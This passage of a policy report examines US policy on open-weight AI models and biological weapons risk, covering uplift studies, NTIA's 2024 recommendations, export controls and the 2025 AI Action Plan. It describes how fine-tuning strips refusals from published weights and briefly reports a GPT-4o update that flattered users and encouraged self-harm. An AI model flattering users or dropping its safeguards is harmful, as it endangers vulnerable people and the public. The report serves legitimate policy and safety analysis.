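# Open-weight AI models and biological misuse risk in US policy, 2025

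## Open weights, fine-tuning and biological misuse

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and change. In 2025 the US administration encouraged American companies to publish such models, which it saw as a competitive asset and a way to spread American values. It also warned that the most capable AI models could help people make chemical and biological weapons. American developers kept releasing open-weight models through the year, including Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Whether the administration's two positions are compatible depends partly on what a developer gives up by publishing a model and partly on how much a model can help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Only the first is fairly well understood.

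### What a developer publishes

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which a comparatively short program uses to turn an input into an output. Training gradually adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text, and by the end they hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge.

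People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition*, reserves the term for models released with the code that produced the weights and with information about the training data. Most developers publish neither. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive license conditions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights are the part an attacker needs.

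The usual alternative is access through a service. A person types into a chat application, or a company's software sends requests over a programming interface, and the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Users do not receive the weights, though some developers let customers adapt a model on those machines. A model that people can reach only through its developer or an approved host is a closed model.

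Researchers and other users have good reasons to want a model's weights. Some research into a model's internal workings requires direct access to them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outside researchers did independent safety work on R1, a model close to the best of its day, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had published it. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to keep patient records on site and avoid depending on one supplier, which might change or retire the model.

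Open-weight models can also cost less to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared several models in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on either of two closed Claude models from Anthropic, compared with an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models from China. The two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released some months earlier.

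Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that open release spreads the power to build and govern AI beyond a few firms and countries. Several of them work for Z.AI, the company behind GLM, so they have an interest in open release, but its critics tend to accept this point and disagree about how much weight it deserves. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite that judgment but omit the condition.

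### Which safeguards survive

A closed service protects against misuse in several layers, and most of them depend on the developer standing between the user and the model.

| Safeguard | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training has taught the model to decline harmful requests | The habit comes with the weights, but a user can train it away |
| Filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | The developer can publish the filter too; a user can leave it off |
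| Monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of misuse in the traffic | The developer sees no traffic from private machines |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who gets an account and can close it | Users need no account |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer can patch the model, restore an older version or shut it off | The developer can stop offering the download; existing copies keep working |

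Some of this protection returns when people use an open model through a commercial host, which can filter and log requests much as a closed service does. But someone with bad intentions can choose a host with looser controls or run the model without one. Of the five layers, only refusals are part of the weights themselves, so much depends on them, and they are unreliable.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. To teach refusals, they train the model on dangerous requests paired with replies that decline them, which adjusts the weights until declining becomes the likely response. The model has already acquired most of its knowledge in the long first phase of training, and fine-tuning mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. A person who holds the weights can therefore train the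 model on replies that comply with dangerous requests, undoing the refusals while leaving the knowledge in place.

Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with little effort. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed protections that developers had designed to resist this kind of tampering. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* puts the time needed at a matter of minutes. Casper and colleagues report that users have already published thousands of open text models with their safeguards trained out. They conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards and that the realistic aim is to make the work burdensome. Training on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident.

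A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for a later user to recover. In a joint experiment with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defenses added after training. Filtering makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, since a determined user can try to teach the model the missing material. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI tested the method on specialized protein models and judged it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

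Fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals. To test this risk before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Adding abilities is harder for an attacker than removing refusals. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models also need so much hardware and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, one group can do the work once and share the altered model with everyone else.

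### Why nobody can take a release back

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show that a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then returned its users to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss, whose weights are public, because each download is a complete working copy on someone else's machine. Casper and colleagues count more than 3 million downloads a month of the larger version from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

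A developer can still ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this would deter many casual users, but a motivated person would find a copy that someone had saved or posted elsewhere. Developers can also release fixes, but nobody has to install them.

A company can release a closed model's weights later, but once it publishes them, it can no longer control who uses the model. Attackers can also modify the published model with better fine-tuning methods and cheaper computing as these become available. Tests before release therefore have to allow for attackers who will have better tools than the testers do.

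### What a model would have to help with

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the resources already available, which in most studies means an internet connection. A model that recites a textbook passage provides almost no uplift, because people can already find the textbook in a library.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages. In outline, these are choosing an agent, obtaining it, producing enough of it, putting it into a usable form and releasing it. The stages depend on one another, so even excellent advice on choosing an agent is of little use to someone who cannot produce enough of it.

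Much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally gain by working in a laboratory and seldom write down, such as what a healthy culture looks like or why a procedure that works on paper has failed in practice. For a long time this was the main reason to think that a chatbot could do little to help a would-be attacker. Models have since learned some of this knowledge. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, observed that it remained unclear how much that score meant for a novice working in a laboratory.

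Two experiments with models from around the middle of 2025 gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult written and computer tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. The study was small, with only ten people doing the written questions, but the effect was large. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

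In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus, with no instruction beyond safety and AI training. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

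There were only nine successes in all, so that comparison is weak evidence by itself. The finer measurements favored the AI group somewhat. Its members got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and a pooled estimate put their chance of success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the others, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those figures are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but a fourfold gain like the one on paper looks unlikely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models of 2026 are considerably stronger, so neither result can be safely applied to them.

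Both studies concern novices. An expert who already has the hands-on skill may need only a missing fact or a quicker way through the literature, and a model can supply those. Novices are far more numerous but need help with nearly every step. Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate over which group gains more. The question matters for policy because a test designed around one group can miss a danger from the other.

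### Thresholds, two measures of risk, and who decides

Developers use such evidence to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which they commit to stronger safeguards or to withholding the model. A model reaches OpenAI's biology threshold, called High capability, if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as having reached High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they had. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its own equivalent threshold. Both companies released the models with added protections, such as filters on requests and answers.

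Only a closed service can use that solution. If an open-weight model reaches the same level, its developer cannot rely on filters to limit the risk and has to weaken the model, delay its release or accept the danger. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should set lower thresholds.

A threshold can measure either marginal or absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. The US government adopted this measure in a 2024 report on open model weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. If every new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes a marginal test while the total risk climbs. Analysts disagree about which measure a rule should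 use.

In mid-2025, the AI industry had no shared standard for deciding when to publish model weights, according to *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The paper compares two companies. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under special protections because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek had published a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, with minimal constraints. General benchmarks do not measure biological risk, so the comparison does not show whether R1 was dangerous, but it does show that each company made its own decision by its own standards.

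As late as November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what the government should do about such models had received surprisingly little attention in the United States. A government that promotes open models and fears biological weapons would seem to need a stated rule for when a model's weights should not be released, which raises the question of who would decide.

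## 2023 to January 2025: the monitoring approach the administration inherited

The Biden administration considered whether to stop developers from publishing model weights, and in 2024 it decided to wait. It thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions but wanted to keep the power to impose them later. In the meantime, federal agencies were to watch for signs of danger, but the administration never settled how much danger would justify restrictions.

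### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Much of this order depended on its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models that had at least tens of billions of weights, were trained on broad data, and could be used for many purposes. These models also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

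The order gave three examples of such threats: help with weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The weapons example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's High threshold sets a similar bar with the word "meaningful". Neither "substantially" nor "meaningful" is tied to a measurement.

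The definition suited open-weight models well because it covered what a model could do after easy modification, regardless of any safeguards the developer had added. A model that refused dangerous requests could therefore qualify if a little fine-tuning would make it answer them.

A company with a qualifying model could still publish the weights, but it had to report to the government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, including any on biological weapons. In these tests, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

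Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A company that had reported was free to release its model to the public.

Biden also ordered work on weapons risk that applied whether or not a model was open. He told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make CBRN weapons and to recommend any rules needed on training, deploying or publishing models. He told agencies that fund biological research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening can stop a dangerous purchase regardless of which model the buyer used.

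Section 4.6 of the order covered open weights. In it, Biden acknowledged that publishing weights could greatly help innovation but warned of "substantial security risks", for example because users can strip out a model's safeguards. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

### NTIA recommends watching and waiting

The department gave the task to its telecommunications agency, NTIA, which received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

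NTIA (2024) announced the report on July 30 under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". So federal officials were both promoting open models and warning about weapons well before the Trump administration did.

NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than they could find on the internet. It thought this might change as models got better at reasoning through many steps, or if developers trained them on specialized or confidential data. The judgment was soon out of date, and about a year later OpenAI was treating some of its models as High capability in biology as a precaution.

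NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models of the same kind, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. When the question was whether to restrict a new model's weights, the risk also had to be greater than the risk from open models already released. NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more harshly than alternatives that were just as risky, and it saw little use in withholding something that people could already download.

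The comparison with earlier releases lets total risk climb in small steps. NTIA partly anticipated this problem, warning that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another, but it proposed no separate limit on total risk.

Timing was a harder problem because researchers mostly study models that are already available. The evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights might therefore arrive only after the developer had published them. NTIA proposed collecting evidence, evaluating it and then acting on it, to give the government some warning.

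Agencies would collect evidence by doing and funding research, and by encouraging or, where appropriate, compelling companies to undergo audits and disclose information. They would also keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators to watch, thresholds for those indicators and a set of possible responses. NTIA wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers published the weights.

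Evaluation depended largely on closed models because the best of them were usually ahead of the best open ones. A dangerous ability would therefore probably appear first in a model whose developer could still control access to it. NTIA called the time before open models caught up the "policymaking runway" and estimated it at months or years. Officials would measure this lag and compare the indicators with their thresholds.

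If a threshold was crossed, the government could restrict the model or reduce the danger in other ways, such as controlling access to dangerous materials. Restrictions ranged from allowing access only through a hosted service to a complete ban on public distribution. The government could also require model-hosting sites to keep out restricted weights. NTIA suggested that some of these measures might be possible under existing export law, while others could need an act of Congress. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

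The plan had a sound basis, because closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. It would work only if officials tested closed models thoroughly and could act before open developers caught up. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### What would have triggered a restriction

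NTIA thought the government should consider intervening when a risk had crossed its threshold and "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". It said restricting access to models should require significant evidence, because restrictions would heavily burden open developers. It set no thresholds, whether as a test score, a level of uplift or an amount of computing power.

NTIA had reasons to distrust thresholds based on model size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, was too small to meet the definition in Executive Order 14110, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools, specialized models for work such as designing proteins, had only hundreds of millions of weights, so a rule based on size could miss dangerous ones.

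The closest thing to a rule in NTIA's report is a worked example in an appendix, about a weapon that a model might help someone make. The response depends on how much training the person would need and how easily they could get the materials. The table shows the cases where NTIA listed restricting models, including open-weight ones, as a possible response.

| Where the person could get materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
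|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In most of the "yes" cases, an agency could restrict models or choose another option, such as restricting the materials. Restricting models was the only option when an average adult or a hobbyist could make the weapon from materials that were already heavily regulated. Presumably NTIA thought that controlling those materials further would help little.

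The doctorate column has no "yes", so the example would never lead to a restriction on the weights of a model that could help only people with advanced training. NTIA had chosen a scenario in which AI increases the number of people able to make a weapon. It treated sophisticated scientists creating more potent weapons as a separate risk and did not work through an example of it.

NTIA used the example to illustrate how officials might decide, and left real thresholds to specialists. Even a "yes" meant only that an agency should consider a restriction. The government therefore had a general standard and a method for making it more precise, but it still lacked a limiting principle, a stated rule for when a model's weights should not be released.

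### Testing advice and export controls in January 2025

The Biden administration issued two more documents on the subject in its last full week. One advised developers on testing their models, and the other imposed the first export controls on model weights.

The advice came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and separate from Britain's AISI. On January 15, 2025, it released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1. The guidelines were voluntary and used the concept of marginal risk. NIST announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that it had revised them to be more useful to developers of open models. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, had commented on the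 first draft and reported that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to test a model much as an attacker would use it, including by fine-tuning it for the best possible performance on dangerous tasks, and to allow for attackers with more resources than the testers. If the remaining risk was too high, the developer should change or delay the release. The institute also recommended a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a model comes out. For open models, it suggested offering the model through a service before publishing the weights, and warned that the options for withdrawing a model would be "severely limited" once the weights were public.

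An appendix on chemical and biological misuse described several kinds of test, from question sets to laboratory trials of uplift. It recommended using harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Developers that could not afford such trials could compare their model with one that others had already studied in the laboratory. If the new model did significantly worse on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the developer might reasonably conclude that its risk was manageable. This could help small developers, provided the earlier study was good.

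The appendix also suggested limiting access to dangerous capabilities. A developer might check users' institutional affiliations and monitor use more closely if a model could help someone make or obtain a biological agent, and allow only very restricted access if it could help turn an agent into a weapon. A developer cannot apply any of these controls to people who have downloaded the weights. Taken literally, the advice would count strongly against publishing the weights of a model with those capabilities, but the institute did not draw that conclusion and left each company to set its own tolerance for risk.

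The export controls came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports. BIS announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 13, 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025). Most of the rule concerned advanced computer chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The cutoff was 10^26 training operations, the same as in Biden's reporting requirement.

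The framework exempted weights that were freely available to the public, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. American export rules generally do not cover published technology, because a license requirement cannot keep something secret once it is public. BIS also judged that, at the time, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

BIS also exempted closed models from its controls if they were less capable than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer who was refused a license could download something better. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

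The arrangement made sense as a way to protect a technological lead, but it did little to limit biological misuse. Public weights were exempt regardless of what the model could do. A company might have needed a license to send a powerful model's weights to a data center abroad, but it could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download without one.

### What survived the change of president

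President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed both the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and the basis for the reporting requirement. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on January 31. It directed officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to write what became the Action Plan.

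The diffusion rule lasted a little longer. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), predicted that the concerns behind it would continue to motivate Trump's officials. That proved true of chips, but BIS withdrew the rule anyway. It announced the rescission on May 13, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of the rule, and issued new guidance on chip exports, as Akin Gump reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Open-weight developers lost nothing, because the rule had never covered them.

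NTIA's report was only advice, so Trump did not need to revoke it, and it remains on the agency's website. The NIST guidelines stayed in draft. The public comment period closed on March 15, 2025, and Jeremy Werner's 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) described the project as still active in August 2025.

Some of the government's monitoring also continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center continued to evaluate AI models, including for biological and chemical weapons risks, with companies' voluntary cooperation. In 2026 Trump signed another executive order, 14409, which the Congressional Research Service describes as expanding voluntary oversight and including some tasks that resemble those in Biden's order.

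CAISI could therefore do part of the collecting and evaluating that NTIA had proposed. No one has published the list of risks with indicators and thresholds, and it may not exist. CAISI could test a model for dangerous biological abilities, but it inherited no threshold for deciding when to advise a developer to keep the weights private.

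## January to July 2025: open models and weapons risk in the AI Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best closed ones. On July 23, the White House released the AI Action Plan, which made leading American open models a goal of federal policy. The plan also ordered work on the risk that AI could help people make weapons, including biological ones, but did not specify what should happen if an American open model turned out to be dangerous.

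### How R1 changed the debate

DeepSeek had published another strong model, V3, in December, and its free chatbot app soon topped the app store rankings. People used the app more than 800 million times in March, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Some commentators called DeepSeek's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. IFP emphasized that China was now giving the whole world models close to the frontier, quickly and for free.

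American startups began building on DeepSeek's open model, which disturbed US officials, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China's government argued that open-source AI would benefit everyone, while critics saw it as a way to spread Beijing's influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

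R1 also weakened the case for withholding American weights. Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, officials would now have to compare a new American model with R1, and a similar model would add little risk because anyone could already download the Chinese one. This argument does not cover an American model that is much better than R1 at the biology that matters for weapons.

After the 2024 election, Fierce Network's *What the Trump win means for open source AI* described a split among Trump's supporters over open models. Vice President-elect JD Vance favored them, while some conservatives thought they threatened American competitiveness. Semafor mentions reports that Chinese researchers had built military applications on Meta's Llama. The security objection that got the most attention was therefore that China would benefit from American work. The worry about biological weapons is different because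 the attacker might be a small group or one person anywhere.

### Vance in Paris

As a senator, Vance had called open source "the solution" in a March 2024 social media post, Fierce Network reports. That July he told a Senate hearing that the heads of large technology companies often warned Congress about AI's dangers, and that rules written under such pressure might mainly benefit those companies, according to VentureBeat's *Trump V.P. pick J.D. Vance praised for comments* (2024). When NTIA published its report later that month, Fortune (2024) mentioned his "strong support for open-source AI".

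Vance's speech at the Paris summit on February 11, 2025, was the new administration's first full statement of its views on AI. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard" worldwide and stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would avoid excessive regulation. He repeated his suspicion of large companies that ask for safety rules. He said the administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students" doing some of the most original work, and that it was writing an action plan to avoid overly cautious rules.

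Startups and graduate students are among the main users of open models, but Vance mentioned neither open models nor biological weapons in the speech. He promised to protect American AI from "theft and misuse" and to close the routes by which adversaries could acquire dangerous AI capabilities. He did not address the conflict between that promise and publishing a model's weights, which adversaries can then download.

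Vance ended his remarks with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such a weapon is dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones, according to the fuller text in lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025). He thought AI was similar and that governments should focus on its opportunities, though he acknowledged that some safety concerns remained. The comparison suits closed models better than open ones, because the developer of a closed model has some control over who uses it.

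### What companies and researchers asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited comments on the plan in February. It received more than 10,000, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Just Security, an online journal, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the respondents in its survey of the submissions.

OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), began with a quotation from Trump's executive order about sustaining America's "global dominance". OpenAI (2025) published a summary the same day. The company described its proposals as a defense of "freedom of intelligence", by which it meant people's freedom to use and benefit from AI. Wiggers (2025) reported that OpenAI also called its Chinese competitor DeepSeek "state-controlled" and proposed that the United States and its close partners ban models produced in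 China.

One of OpenAI's reasons was that Chinese law can force companies to hand over their users' data. Wiggers found it unclear whether OpenAI wanted to ban DeepSeek's online service, its open models or both. The difference matters because running R1 on a private computer sends DeepSeek no data. *OpenAI, Labeling DeepSeek State-Subsidized, Calls for Ban* reports that OpenAI also compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models because the Communist Party could pressure the company. That objection could apply to open weights too. Both objections were about who controlled DeepSeek and did not depend on R1's biological capabilities.

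Other respondents argued directly for open models. The AI Alliance, which Meta had helped found, urged the government to support open AI as a form of American leadership. According to Semafor, Meta had already run publicity campaigns for open models under Biden, whose administration people in the industry saw as less friendly to them. The nonprofit research institute Ai2 also sent comments. Nathan Lambert, who helped write them, explains in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that he wanted the government to support "fully open" models. Developers of such models publish training data and code along with the weights, so that researchers can study how a model came to behave as it does.

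Biosecurity groups had their own requests. According to Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for mandatory screening of DNA orders, a way for DNA suppliers to share customer data, and an instruction to CAISI to prioritize biological risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Public Comment Response to RFI* described the group's work since 2023 on the growing overlap between AI and the life sciences.

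The administration gave both groups much of what they wanted, which CSET thinks helps explain the plan's warm reception. The White House could promise both support for open models and screening of DNA orders because the two do not conflict. A conflict arises only when an open model is good enough at biology to be dangerous, and the White House could write its plan without deciding what to do in that case.

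### Competition and values

The White House began the open-model passage with practical benefits that don't depend on competition with China. Startups can adapt an open model without depending on another company. Businesses and governments can use one with sensitive data that they can't send to an outside supplier. Academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

The first of the plan's two strategic arguments for open models is about competition. The White House wrote that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become "global standards" in parts of business and research. People who adopt a model build software around it and learn how it behaves, which gives them a reason to choose its successor. The passage does not mention China, but readers at the time saw the connection. Lambert observed that startups mostly used Qwen, a family of open models from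 the Chinese company Alibaba, although larger American companies were more hesitant. Caleb Withers, commenting on the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025), a publication of the Center for a New American Security, wrote that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and use.

The other argument is about values. The White House wanted America to have "leading open models founded on American values". It didn't define that phrase in this passage, but the preceding one suggests what it meant. There, it called for AI that respects free speech and pursues objective truth instead of "social engineering agendas", and told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. If much of the world gets its information from AI models, the people who train those models have some influence over what others read.

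Open models are an awkward way to spread values because recipients can change them. Michael Depp, also writing for CNAS, suggested that the government support efforts to retrain Chinese open models to stop repeating the Chinese Communist Party's views, and release the results. CNAS had recommended something similar in March. Other people can retrain American models in the same way, and the same technique removes refusals to help with weapons. Most users will probably keep the values a developer trains into an open model, which may be enough for cultural influence, but a biological attack requires only one user who changes them.

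Lambert worried instead that arguments about American and Chinese values would get mixed up with the domestic dispute over "woke AI". He acknowledged that Chinese models often repeat simple official talking points, but he wanted American developers to compete by making more useful technology.

The competitive argument is the harder one to reconcile with the plan's concern about weapons. An American open model will not replace Qwen or DeepSeek unless it is about as good, and the White House warned later in the plan that the most powerful models might soon help people make weapons. The more the policy succeeded, the closer open models would come to that level of capability. The values argument also has this problem, because a weak model would have few users even if its values were admirable.

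### What the three passages order

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* puts its passage on open models in the first part, on innovation. Its passages on evaluating frontier models (the most capable models of their time) and on biosecurity come at the end of the third part, on diplomacy and security. Each passage ends with a list of recommended actions, summarized here from the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

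| Passage | Recommended action | Who should carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Improve the market for computing power, so that startups and academics can avoid long contracts | NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation, with industry |
| Open models | Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software | The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) |
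| Open models | Prepare NAIRR to operate permanently | No lead agency named |
| Open models | Publish a new national plan for AI research | OSTP |
| Open models | Bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses | NTIA |
| Frontier models | Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers | CAISI, with agencies that have expertise in CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks |
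| Frontier models | Assess adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, foreign influence and capabilities | CAISI, with national security agencies |
| Frontier models | Recruit leading AI researchers | NIST, CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments, and intelligence agencies |
| Frontier models | Build and update national security evaluations | CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions |
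| Biosecurity | Require federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers | No lead agency named |
| Biosecurity | Help DNA suppliers share data, to catch fraudulent or malicious customers | OSTP |
| Biosecurity | Build and update national security evaluations | CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions |

These were proposals. CSET notes that Trump signed three executive orders the same day to put parts of the plan into effect, but they dealt with data center permits, exports of American AI and ideological bias in models the government buys. None addressed open weights or biosecurity.

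The White House asked NTIA to encourage small businesses to use open models, and did not mention the monitoring that the agency had proposed in 2024.

None of the five actions on open models depends on whether a model is safe. Under Hopkins's proposal for biological data, CAISI would identify datasets that could help cause a pandemic, and scientists would have to control access to them in return for federal funding or government-funded computing. The White House could have set a similar condition for models, since developers that want subsidized computing have a reason to accept one. For example, it could have asked developers that use NAIRR to test for biological misuse before publishing their models.

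The plan also proposed a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to supply data for training future biological models. Hopkins thought the program should leave out organisms that could cause epidemics or pandemics, or at least secure the data. Once such data is public, developers are less able to keep it out of other people's models.

### "Fundamentally up to the developer"

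The White House wrote that "whether and how" to release an open or closed model was "fundamentally up to the developer", though the government should "create a supportive environment for open models".

The sentence described the law accurately, since no company needed a federal agency's approval to publish a model. It also protected companies that wanted to keep their models closed. Lambert read it partly as an explanation of why leading Western companies published so few open models, which bring in little money. He reasoned that if the choice was theirs, the government should mostly stay out of their way and help other organizations build open models.

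The plan leaves developers to decide "whether and how" to release a model but doesn't indicate what should make them decide against release. The decision includes how thoroughly to test a model and whether to offer it through a service before publishing the weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had given advice on both in January, in draft guidelines that NIST never finished. The White House did not tell developers to follow that advice or to write their own standards.

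The word "fundamentally" leaves some room for exceptions. Withers recalled NTIA's finding that the evidence could not rule out future restrictions, and he judged this position "arguably not precluded" by the plan, but he still thought catching up with China's open models should come first for now. His reading is reasonable, since a White House that wanted to rule out restrictions forever could have used a stronger word. But NTIA had at least described a general standard for intervening. The Action Plan has no standard for when the exception would apply, so the government was further from a limiting principle in July 2025 than a year earlier.

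### If an open model does badly

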